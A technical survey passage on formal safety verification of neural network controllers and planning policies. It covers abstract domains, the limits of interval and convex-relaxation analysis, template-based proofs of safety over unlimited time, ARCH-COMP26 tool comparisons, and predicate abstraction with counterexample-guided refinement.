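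The template succeeds because its directions fit the rotation angle. If the system rotated by one radian (about 57 degrees) per step, no finite template could prove safety for all time. Under this rotation, the states that follow from a single point come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle through it. An invariant that includes its own boundary would therefore have to contain the full circle through each of its points. A finite union of polygons cannot do this, because only finitely many of its points, all of them corners, lie farthest from the origin. A disc of radius √2 would prove safety, but no finite template can represent a disc. With enough directions, a template could still prove safety for any fixed number of steps.

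### What a better network can and cannot fix

The precision the analysis loses also depends on the network's weights, so one could try to train networks that suit a simple domain. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that suitable networks exist. For any continuous function f with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n whose outputs interval analysis can bound closely on every box in that set. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the range that interval analysis computes for n contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ].

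The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps whose computed range always stays between 0 and 1. It does not cover how to find such a network by training or how large the network must be. A special construction is needed because interval analysis can give different ranges for networks that compute the same function. In the paper's example, two networks compute a function that falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1. Interval analysis gives the correct range for one and 0 to 1.5 for the other.

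The tolerance δ is essential, as Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so we can also require the correct sign within any distance ε < 1 of each point. No feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size, lets interval analysis prove this for every ε < 1.

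The function 1 − |x| has the correct sign wherever one is required. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −ε and ε, interval analysis allows both ReLUs to equal ε at the same time, although one of them is always zero. The resulting lower bound is 1 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1 − ε, so interval analysis can prove the function positive only for ε < 1/2.

Other networks do better, but a general theorem shows that none of them can reach 1. Suppose a ReLU network gives the same output y for every input in a non-empty, closed and bounded set N. Then some box in the relative interior of the smallest box around N (strictly inside it in every dimension where the smallest box has any width) has a computed range that includes y. In the three-point problem, the output has to change sign at −1 and 1, so it is 0 at both. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore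 has a computed range that includes 0, and the proof fails for that interval and every interval that contains it.

The two results are compatible. For a radius of 0.99, the first theorem guarantees a network that interval analysis can verify. No single network works for all radii below 1, because the true margin shrinks towards zero as the radius approaches 1, and any fixed error eventually exceeds it. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why the best provably robust image classifiers of the time reached only about 60 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, while ordinary ones exceeded 95 percent. The three-point theorem seems weak support for that, since it concerns only margins close to zero.

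Their theorem about networks with one hidden layer is more relevant, because it also applies to comfortable margins. It uses the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. For any α greater than 0 and at most 1, interval analysis cannot prove that any such network classifies ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points correctly everywhere within distance α. For α = 1/2, this rules out a proof for nine or more points. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify the points correctly at every distance below 1, so the theorem limits only what interval analysis can prove. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks.

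Shapes tighter than boxes also have a limit. Salman and colleagues studied methods that replace each nonlinear layer with a convex enclosure, for convex sets of inputs. For ReLUs, the best such enclosure is the triangle. Other methods keep the original problem and bound it through its Lagrangian dual, which turns constraints into penalties. Salman and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer enclosure and this dual give exactly the same bound for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max pooling with disjoint windows, so switching between the two approaches does not tighten the bound.

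Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation exactly on image classifiers. The input changes they could prove harmless were only slightly larger than those from an existing, faster method. The smallest changes that produced a successful attack were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the changes proved harmless. This limit does not apply to exact solvers or to methods that treat several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) exceeded it by enclosing single neurons more tightly, which improved verification substantially.

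Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions a ReLU network can compute while still allowing precise analysis, meaning that the computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box. For continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable, more precise abstract domains cover more functions. Intervals can be precise for all functions that only rise or only fall. Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation can also be precise for all convex functions, and methods that treat a whole layer of neurons jointly can be precise for every such piecewise linear function.

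With two variables, the triangle analysis can't be precise even for a function as simple as the larger of x and y, whichever finite ReLU network computes it. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper limit for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, but the true maximum is 1. The function is easy to bound directly, without a network, because it never falls when x or y rises, so its maximum is at the top corner of the box.

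An error of 0.5 is harmless if the safety claim has more slack than that. These theorems imply that some claims with little or no slack will be unprovable, but not that any particular controller will be impossible to verify.

### What splitting recovers

Verifiers can recover precision by cutting the input set into pieces and analyzing each one separately. Cutting the square in the last example into four quarters lowers the bound on the larger of x and y from 1.5 to 1.25, and cutting it into sixteen pieces lowers the bound to 1.125, so halving the width of the pieces halves the error. Cutting along the line x = y, where the neuron switches, removes the error completely, since the output is x on one side and y on the other. Exact solvers such as Reluplex split on neurons in this way.

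Splitting helps much less when errors build up over time. In the rotating system, cutting the starting square into quarters lowers the box bound on |x₁| after two steps from 2 to 1.5, but after three steps the bound is 2.12 and the false alarm returns. The box around each piece still grows by a factor of √2 per step, so each additional step requires roughly twice as many pieces. No finite number of pieces proves safety for all time, whereas the eight-direction template needs no splitting.

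### Proving safety for unlimited time

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) used templates to prove that neural policies keep a system safe however long it runs. They describe their method as the first to do this. Earlier closed-loop methods proved safety only for a fixed number of steps, and a policy that is safe for the length of a training episode may still fail later.

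The method starts with the set of initial states and computes an enclosure of the states reachable after one step, then after two, and so on. It stops with a proof of safety when the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones and no set contains an unsafe state. The union is then an invariant. If a set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive. The method may also run forever.

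Each enclosure is a collection of template polyhedra. To take a step, the method considers every combination of an action, a case of the dynamics (such as a ball in flight or hitting the ground) and a polyhedron from the current collection. For each direction of the template, it then solves an optimization problem to find how far the next state can lie in that direction, starting from any state in the polyhedron for which the policy chooses that action. The result fixes the position of one face of the new polyhedron.

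The optimization problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. The whole numbers represent the ReLUs. If a neuron has the weighted sum v and the output z, the program adds a switch s that is 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

- 0 ≤ z − v ≤ M·s
- 0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − s)

When s = 0, the constraints force z to equal v, so the neuron is active. When s = 1, they force z to be 0 and v to be at most 0. Other constraints require the chosen action's output to be at least as high as every other output, and linear equations link the old state, the observation and the next state. Bounded disturbances and sensor errors are extra variables.

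This encoding describes the network exactly, as long as M is at least as large as any value a neuron can take. If the dynamics are linear or piecewise linear, the method loses precision only when it encloses the result within the template's faces. If they are nonlinear, it also loses precision because it splits the relevant variables' ranges into small intervals and bounds the outcome on each with interval arithmetic.

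People choose the template's directions. Bacci and colleagues supply templates with each environment model and reuse them for all policies trained on that problem. They tested policies with two hidden layers on three problems. They tried boxes and octagons first, then designed a custom template where both failed. Each policy had a limit of 300 seconds. The times below are averages over the successful proofs.

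| Problem | Template | Policies proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | Custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s per step | Custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s per step | Custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

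The bouncing ball has only two variables, height and velocity. The policy can hit the ball downwards to keep it bouncing, and any reasonable template works.

In the cruise control problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy either accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The state is unsafe if the distance between the cars falls to zero. A box bounds the two positions separately, so it includes states that pair the follower's furthest forward position with the leader's furthest back. In the example the paper illustrates, these states include a collision that cannot happen.

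Octagons can bound the difference between two variables, so they capture the distance and avoid this false alarm. But they also bound each car's absolute position. Both cars keep driving, so the set at each step lies further along the road than all the earlier ones. It never fits inside them, so the analysis never ends.

The custom template bounds four quantities from above and below: the follower's acceleration, the leader's speed, the difference in speed and the distance. This gives it eight directions, while an octagon over the six variables has 72. The template succeeds because it omits information that the octagons keep, including absolute position. Without bounds on position, its polyhedra extend infinitely far along the road, so a later set can fit inside an earlier one.

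In the row with sensor errors, the method could prove only five of the policies safe. The other 17 may be dangerous, or the method may have raised false alarms or run out of time on them. The experiment therefore does not establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe when the readings are slightly wrong.

In the cart-pole problem, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and a state is unsafe if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. Boxes and octagons over all four variables failed for every policy. The successful template is an octagon over just the pole's angle and angular velocity. These are the variables in the nonlinear equations, and interval arithmetic needs bounds on them. The template can leave out the cart's position because Bacci and colleagues had removed the usual limits on it from the problem. Their proof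 therefore allows the cart to roll away indefinitely, and this template could not have shown that the cart stays on a track.

Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. It first analyzes the network alone to find the ranges of observations for which the network may choose each action, then uses those ranges as conditions in the model. This approach failed for every policy, so solving for the network and the dynamics together seems to matter at least as much as the directions do.

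The paper leaves refining templates automatically to future work. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) recounts that Bacci and Parker later extended templates to policies with random outcomes. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti extended proofs over unlimited time to several agents acting together and to networks with memory. They show that if linear constraints describe the system, an algorithm can always settle claims about a fixed number of steps, which is not true of claims about unlimited time. Their tool can use either fast bounds that over-approximate or a slower MILP that is exact for a given number of steps.

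### The 2026 competition

The clearest recent comparison of domains for closed loops is ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition between verification tools. In its 2026 category for neural network controllers, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which generalize zonotopes so that the sets can have curved edges.
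- CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network. For the physical system it uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system.
- immrax uses either intervals or polytopes that it describes by their faces, with linear bounds for the network in both cases.

The next table gives some of the running times. The number in brackets is how many pieces the team cut the set of start states into.

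| Benchmark and time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller, 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 s | No proof | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | No proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training, 6 s | 412 s (recursive) | 135 s (640) | No proof |
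| Navigation, robust training, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |

No domain is best on every benchmark. Polynomial zonotopes handled the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than linear bounds with splitting, but they produced no result on the double pendulum, where the other two tools succeeded. The comparison is rough because the tools are written in different programming languages and the teams tuned their settings for each benchmark. People thus still choose much of the abstraction by hand when they set the number of pieces and the orders of the polynomials.

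The two navigation rows concern the same task and networks of the same size. The designers trained the second controller on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA's time fell from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds.

Every property in this category covers at most 40 seconds of simulated time, and the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons. Even so, nearly everyone had trouble with two benchmarks. CORA verified the competition's cart-pole only after the range of start states was shrunk to 40 percent in each dimension. Nobody verified the full version of a spacecraft docking task, in which the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance. Sasaki and colleagues report that the lists of solved and unsolved instances hardly changed from 2025.

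immrax was often the fastest, with 0.12 seconds on cruise control, but it solved a different problem. In the benchmarks the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, whereas immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. On a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification. With continuous reactions the same controller violates it, and immrax found a simulated run that does so. The two answers differ because the environment models do.

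### A learned rule that picks the domain

Charon, a tool that Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Optimization and Abstraction*, chooses the domain automatically. It checks single decisions of image classifiers, namely whether the network assigns the same class to every input in a given region.

Charon first uses numerical optimization to search the region for a counterexample, an input where the correct class has the smallest lead over any other class. If the lead is zero or negative, the property is false. Otherwise, a learned rule uses the input found, the network and the region to choose a domain, either intervals or zonotopes, and how many of these sets the analysis may keep at once. If the analysis fails to prove the property, a second learned rule decides where to cut the region in two, and Charon starts again on each half.

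Anderson and colleagues set the parameters of both rules by Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning a system through repeated trials, on a set of training problems. They thought good rules were hard to write by hand because the rules have many parameters and networks are difficult to interpret. In tests on hundreds of properties, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as the earlier verifier ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

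The learned rules select among analyses that people have already shown to be sound, so a bad choice can only waste time. If a language model writes the analysis itself, the analysis needs a separate check for soundness.

An example from the paper shows why the choice of domain can matter. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should always score class B above class A. Analysis with a single zonotope appears to allow a tie, with both classes scoring 1.2, while analysis with two zonotopes, one for each case of a ReLU, proves the property. The single zonotope comes from AI², the analyser on which Charon builds. AI² splits the set at the ReLU and then joins the two parts in one larger zonotope. The rule with two parallel lines would have sufficed here, because it shows that B leads by at least 0.1, the true minimum. So two tools that both use zonotopes can differ in what they can prove, depending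 on how each one encloses a ReLU.

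## Planning policies with predicates supplied by hand

Boxes, zonotopes and templates suit systems with continuous variables, such as the angle of a pole. Planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, have whole-number variables and a short list of actions, and an action may have several possible outcomes. In 2022 Vinzent and colleagues tested policy predicate abstraction (PPA), which keeps only the transitions the policy takes, on four such problems. They chose the predicates themselves and varied how many they used, so their experiments show how strongly the computation needed for a proof depends on that choice.

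### The definition

A predicate in PPA is a linear constraint on the variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y, or a combination of such constraints. Given a set of predicates, an abstract state A assigns true or false to each of them, and [A] is the set of concrete states that fit this assignment. Write π(s) for the action that the policy π chooses in state s. PPA contains a transition from A to B under action a exactly when the environment model allows a to lead from some state s to a state s′ such that

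- s is in [A],
- s′ is in [B], and
- π(s) = a.

Ordinary predicate abstraction has the same definition without the third condition. The definition works for any kind of policy, as long as a program can decide whether such a step exists. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, for example, applies it to policies made of decision trees.

To build the abstraction, the verifier starts with the abstract states that contain a start state and searches forwards. An abstract state A may have many successors, because its concrete states may lead to different abstract states. To find these successors, the verifier assigns truth values to the predicates one at a time and fills in any values that follow from earlier choices (if x ≥ 8 is true, so is x ≥ 5). For each complete assignment B, it tests whether a transition from A to B exists.

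### The transition test

An SMT solver decides whether each transition exists. Vinzent and colleagues first give a small example without a policy. Two variables x and y range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an operator with the guard x ≥ y subtracts 1 from x. To find out whether this operator can make the predicate false, the solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy the following constraints, where x′ is the new value of x:

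- x, y and x′ all lie between 0 and 5
- x ≥ y
- x′ = x − 1
- x′ ≤ y − 1

One solution is x = y = 1, so the transition exists. The constraints force x and y to be equal, which leaves five possible states, from (1, 1) to (5, 5).

The encoding includes the policy by feeding x and y into the network and adding two constraints for each hidden neuron, one for its weighted sum and one for the ReLU. If the network has three outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃, and the operator belongs to the second action, the constraints n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃ complete the encoding. If the policy selects another action in all five states, the solver finds no solution and the abstraction has no such transition.

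The strict inequalities leave out states where the two highest outputs are equal, although the policy still picks an action there. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but a proof that uses this encoding relies on there being none.

### Cheaper tests

The network makes the full test take a lot of computation, so the verifier first runs easier checks that a transition must pass to pass the full test. It can check whether the operator could lead from A to B if the policy were ignored, which doesn't involve the network. It can also check whether the operator applies in at least one state in [A], or whether the policy chooses the action in at least one state in [A]. If either of these last two checks fails, a whole group of transitions is ruled out.

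The most useful simplification, called continuous relaxation, lets the variables take fractional values. This makes the question suitable for Marabou, the solver for ReLU networks also used in the aircraft experiments. If Marabou finds no solution among the real numbers, there is none among the whole numbers either.

If Marabou finds a solution, it may be one that cannot occur, such as x = y = 2.5 in the example. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It runs Marabou twice more, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or has ruled out every branch. The process must end because each variable has a limited range.

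Without these shortcuts, the verifier relied on Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, and built the abstraction in just a few cases. Using Marabou to screen out impossible transitions helped, but the method scaled well only when branch and bound replaced Z3 for every query about the network. Skipping the exact test altogether was slightly faster still. The resulting abstraction may include transitions that don't exist, so the method remains sound but can raise more false alarms.

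### Four planning problems

In Racetrack, a car has to cross a grid without hitting a wall. In Blocksworld, a hand picks up blocks and puts them down. The 8-puzzle has eight sliding tiles on a three-by-three board. In Transport, a truck takes 15 packages along a road with ten locations, the last of which lies across a bridge.

| Problem | Start states | Unsafe condition |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 1,000 | The car has hit a wall |
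| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 202 | All blocks are on the table |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 4,139 | All blocks are on the table |
| 8-puzzle | 4,900 | One particular tile is on one particular square |
| Transport | More than 11.7 million | The truck crosses the bridge with more than one package |

Moves in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle can fail, and each failure adds one to a cost counter for that block or tile. Racetrack omits move failures because, if any acceleration might fail, the car could always end up hitting a wall.

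For each problem, Vinzent and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The training rewarded reaching a goal and penalized unsafe states. Some of the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies take the cost counters into account, and others do not.

All the predicates in the experiments have the form v ≥ c, where v is a variable and c is a number. The first predicate for a variable cuts its range in half, and later ones halve the intervals that remain. The largest set of predicates separates every value of every variable, so each abstract state is a single concrete state.

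The researchers also decided which variables to refine first. In Racetrack they refined all the variables together. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle they left the cost counters until last, since these matter least to safety. In Transport they began with the truck's location.

### Why the best point lies in the middle

Vinzent and colleagues plotted the time needed to build the abstraction against the number of predicates, expressed as a percentage of the largest set. On Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, the time is lowest in the middle of the range. The low point is at 40 percent in one Blocksworld task and 56 percent in the other. A year later, Vinzent and colleagues called this shape highly characteristic and noted that the computation is often infeasible away from the low point.

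A small set of predicates produces few abstract states, but each one covers a large region of the network's inputs. Many neurons are active for some inputs in such a region and inactive for others, so the solver has many combinations to work through. This is why Transport was extremely slow with small predicate sets. In a smaller 2021 study of Racetrack, Vinzent and colleagues found that running time followed the number of abstract states only when the predicates were fine-grained. With coarse predicates, it depended mainly on how long Marabou took per query.

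Using many predicates makes each question easier but creates far more of them. Ten variables with one threshold each allow 2^10, or 1,024, abstract states. With three thresholds each, they allow 4^10, or more than a million.

Extra predicates can also save time, because a finer abstraction contains fewer false transitions, so the search reaches fewer abstract states. Fixing the policy strengthens this effect. On Racetrack, PPA took longer than ordinary predicate abstraction with small and medium predicate sets. With large sets, verifying the neural policy with PPA took less time than analyzing everything the car could do. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the networks being small.

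The time doesn't always rise when the abstraction becomes very fine. In the 2021 study, it eventually fell when there was one start state and no random failures, because the car then follows a single path and a fine abstraction contains little besides that path. In Blocksworld, however, failed moves can raise each cost counter separately, so the number of reachable abstract states grows very quickly once the predicates distinguish the counters' values.

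### What the predicates could prove

In Blocksworld, the low point comes when the predicates distinguish every value of every variable except the cost counters. With those predicates, the verifier also proved the policies safe from all start states. On the 8-puzzle, the same choice of variables was enough to prove safety from 4,839 of the 4,900 start states, and smaller sets were enough for many of these. Some of the remaining 61 may be false alarms, but at least one 8-puzzle policy is unsafe, because a separate search found a two-step path to the forbidden position.

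The best abstraction therefore has full detail on some variables and none on others. The figures of 40 and 56 percent depend on how many values the counters have, so they are not a guide for other problems. If the counters in the first task could count twice as far, the same useful predicates would make up only about 25 percent of the largest set.

On Racetrack, the verifier proved nothing until it had every predicate, and by then the abstraction no longer grouped any states together. One likely reason is that a crash depends on position and velocity together, and separate bounds on each variable describe that combination badly. PPA allows predicates that combine variables, but the experiment didn't include any. The experiment also refined all the variables at the same rate, so it doesn't show that every coarser abstraction of Racetrack must fail.

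### Comparison with enumeration and bounded search

Explicitly enumerating the states the policy can reach settled each Racetrack policy in less than a second but exceeded the 4-gigabyte memory limit on all the other problems.

That result somewhat overstates PPA's advantage. The 8-puzzle has only 9! = 362,880 tile arrangements, which a computer can easily list, but the cost counters multiply the number of states. If a policy ignores the counters, someone could probably delete them from the model by hand and enumerate the remaining states, though Vinzent and colleagues did not try this. The shortcut doesn't work for policies that take costs into account, because the counters then influence which action the network chooses. PPA has a real advantage for these policies, because the solver can still check whether any combination of counter values leads to a given action.

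Bounded model checking uses the solver to search for an unsafe path of one step, then two steps, and so on. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the constraints, whereas a transition test in PPA uses only one copy. The next table gives the results within 12 hours. The three entries in each cell are for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per hidden layer.

| Problem | Steps in the shortest unsafe path found | Longest path length checked |
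|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 11, 7 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | None | 6, 5, 4 |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | None | 5, 5, 4 |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | 2, none, none | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | None | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1, 1, none | 2, 1, 0 |

Bounded search is useful for finding short paths to unsafe states, but it is weak evidence of safety. In Blocksworld, picking up a block and putting it down are separate actions, so moving three blocks takes six steps, and a five-step search doesn't cover it. Searching further can also be impractical, since even a single step took 5.7 hours for the medium-sized Transport network.

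### What a user would have to know in advance

To find the best point without trial and error, a user would need to know which variables the proof can ignore, and the unsafe condition alone doesn't show which ones. The cost counters have nothing to do with how many blocks are on the table, but a policy that considers costs might put blocks in dangerous places when one counter is high. The researchers guessed that the counters wouldn't matter, and the proofs confirmed this for their Blocksworld policies. With a differently trained network, the same predicates could produce a false alarm or expose a real danger.

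The user would also have to guess how large a region the solver can handle, which depends on the network's size and weights. Vinzent and colleagues later called the manual choice of predicates the "central weakness" of these results, and then automated it.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each result holds for only one start condition because the verifier explores only the abstract states reachable from it. Building the abstraction for all states would let the verifier check any start condition, but Vinzent and colleagues found that restricting the search was crucial to making the method practical.

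A successful proof covers a little more than the start condition. The abstract states reached by the search form an invariant, so every concrete state in them is a safe place to start. For the cart on the track, the proof with x ≥ 8 covers all starts from 0 to 7, although the start condition included only 0 and 1. Extending the start condition beforehand can add little to the running time, as it did in the 2021 Racetrack study when the number of random start states rose from 100 to 1,000.

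The environment models contain simplifications that no choice of predicates can correct. The Racetrack model checks for a collision only where each move ends, so a fast car can jump over a wall and still count as safe. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that a discrete model faithfully represents a robot's environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

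The 2022 experiments also let a policy choose an action that isn't available in the current state. The run then stops, so it can't go on to reach an unsafe state. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) prevents this by restricting the policy to the highest-scoring action among those available. Under this restriction, the verifier found an 8-puzzle policy unsafe that had passed as safe under the old rule. The policy had 32 neurons per layer and didn't account for costs.

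## The same policies with predicates found from counterexamples

The 2022 experiments required the user to guess which variables a proof could ignore and how large a region of states the solver could handle. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues automated both decisions. Their algorithm starts with no predicates and uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) to add some only when a proof attempt fails.

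It wasn't obvious that this would work, because a refinement loop begins with coarse abstractions, which had been slow to build for these policies. Vinzent and Hoffmann therefore asked, in an earlier workshop version of the same work, *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, how to find suitable predicates automatically and whether the search would take too long to be useful.

### False alarms that come from the policy

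In ordinary predicate abstraction, a counterexample is spurious when the system cannot make the required moves from the states it actually reaches. With a policy, a counterexample can also be spurious because the policy picks a different action in one of those states, even if the system allows every move on the path. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness.

In a variation on the cart example, the policy goes forward (adding 2) at positions 0 to 4, back (subtracting 1) at positions 5 to 7, and forward again from position 8. The cart may start anywhere from 0 to 7, and positions with x ≥ 9 are unsafe. The predicate x ≥ 9 gives the abstract states 0–8 and 9–11. The abstraction has a "forward" transition from 0–8 to 9–11, because the policy moves the cart from 8 to 10. The solver returns position 8 as the witness, the concrete state that shows this transition exists.

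To check whether the alarm is real, the verifier looks for a start position from which "forward" leads to 9 or beyond. Position 7 is one, because the system allows a move from 7 to 9. But the policy moves the cart back at 7, so the cart never makes that move.

The usual refinement cannot remove this false alarm. The weakest precondition of x ≥ 9 under "forward" is x ≥ 7, which leaves positions 7 and 8 in the same group, so the abstraction still combines a possible start at 7 with the policy's choice to go forward at 8. The proof needs a predicate that separates 7 from 8, where the policy's decision changes.

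### One round of refinement

Each round begins with an unsafe path in the abstraction. The verifier keeps the abstract state in which the path starts and the sequence of operators along it, then works through three steps:

1. It checks whether the system could carry out the operators if the policy were ignored. For longer and longer pieces of the path, an SMT solver looks for a suitable start state. These queries leave out the network, so they are cheap. If the solver finds no start state, the verifier takes the condition that failed (an operator's guard or the unsafe condition) and adds it as a predicate, along with its weakest preconditions at each earlier step.
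2. If the whole sequence is possible, the solver returns one concrete path. The verifier runs the network on each state along this path. If the policy picks the required action every time, the path is real and the policy is unsafe.
3. If the policy picks another action somewhere, the verifier takes the first state where this happens and adds predicates that separate it from other states. It adds their weakest preconditions too.

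The weakest preconditions are necessary because an earlier group may contain some states that lead into one half of a newly split group and some that lead into the other. For example, if the verifier needs x < 8 after one forward move, it also adds x < 6, because x + 2 < 8 exactly when x < 6. The abstraction can then record from the start of the path whether the condition will hold at the end.

Vinzent and colleagues tried two methods for step 3. Concretization exclusion separates the state where the policy disagreed from every other state. For each variable v, with value c in that state, it adds the predicates v ≤ c − 1 and v ≥ c + 1. Witness splitting separates the state only from the witness. For each variable v on which the two differ, it adds v < w if the witness's value w is higher and v > w if it is lower.

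On the cart, witness splitting compares position 7 with the witness, position 8, and adds x < 8:

| Round | Predicates | Abstract states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0–11 | Start and unsafe positions share a group; add x ≥ 9 |
| 2 | x ≥ 9 | 0–8; 9–11 | Policy goes back at 7; add x < 8 |
| 3 | x ≥ 9, x < 8 | 0–7; 8; 9–11 | Proof |

From 0–7, the policy always moves to a position in 0–7, so the search never reaches 8 or the unsafe group. Concretization exclusion would add x ≤ 6 and x ≥ 8 in round 2, giving the groups 0–6, 7, 8 and 9–11. This also completes the proof, but with one more predicate and one more group. In a system with twenty variables, concretization exclusion may add forty bounds for one state, while witness splitting adds at most twenty.

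Both methods approximate the policy's decision boundary, which separates states where the policy picks the required action from states where it doesn't. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) kept witness splitting when they extended the method to probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

### Why the loop ends

Step 2 tests only one concrete path, although the policy might follow the same operators from a different start state, so the verifier can mistake a real danger for a false alarm. Suppose the cart may also start at 8. The solver looks for a start position from which "forward" leads to 9 or beyond, and it may return 7 instead of 8. The policy goes back at 7, so the verifier adds x < 8. In the next round, position 8 is in a group of its own, so the solver has to return it, and the verifier finds the real path from 8 to 10.

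A complete test would need a query with one copy of the network for every step of the path, the same requirement that made bounded model checking so slow. Vinzent and colleagues proved that the loop reaches the right answer without such a test. Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that previously shared a group. N concrete states can form at most N groups, so the loop can refine at most N − 1 times before it finds a proof or a real unsafe path.

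The new predicates always separate at least two states. An abstract path can be treated as a chain of witnesses, where the step from one witness ends in the same group as the next witness, but not necessarily in the same state. The new predicates may put those two states in different groups, which breaks the chain. If the chain doesn't break, the predicates must have separated its first witness from the start state of the replayed path.

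This guarantee has limited practical value because the number of states can be enormous. A particular false alarm can also remain after a round of refinement, and the theorem guarantees only that the loop will eventually remove it.

### Making each round cheaper

A round can stop as soon as it finds one unsafe abstract path, so the order of the search matters. Vinzent and colleagues first explore the abstract states that most resemble an unsafe state. They measure this by counting the predicates whose truth value differs from what the unsafe condition requires. In the last abstraction of the cart, an unsafe position makes x ≥ 9 true and x < 8 false. The group 0–7 differs on both predicates and scores 2, while the group containing only 8 scores 1.

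The verifier also reuses results from earlier rounds. If no transition exists between two groups, none exists between smaller groups inside them. If a transition does exist, it still exists from the smaller group containing its witness to the one containing the witness's successor.

### What the loop proved

Vinzent and colleagues used the problems from 2022 except Racetrack, which plain enumeration solves easily. They included a version of Blocksworld with four blocks. Each of the nine tasks had three policies, one for each of the network sizes used before, for a total of 27. The verifier had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per policy. The table gives the results for witness splitting, with times in seconds.

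| Problem | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | Safe, 9 | Safe, 13 | Safe, 82 |
| 4 blocks, with costs | Safe, 370 | Safe, 604 | Safe, 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | Safe, 255 | Safe, 281 | Safe, 5,934 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | Safe, 2,413 | Safe, 1,324 | Open |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | Safe, 29,156 | Open | Open |
| 8 blocks, with costs | Unsafe, 169 | Open | Open |
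| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | Unsafe, 281 | Safe, 39,868 | Safe, 42,286 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | Unsafe, 8,039 | Open | Open |
| Transport | Unsafe, 1.3 | Unsafe, 64 | Unsafe, 1.4 |

Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. Concretization exclusion solved 17 of the 27. It was faster on 11 of them, mostly easier ones, where adding many predicates at once quickly makes the abstraction fine enough. On larger problems it adds too many predicates. For the smallest six-block policy that takes costs into account, it took more than eleven times as long as witness splitting.

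The successful safety proofs used between 19 and 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues put the method's practical limit at around 80, with some exceptions. The two 8-puzzle proofs were among the exceptions. They used 123 and 128 predicates, and both finished less than an hour before the time limit.

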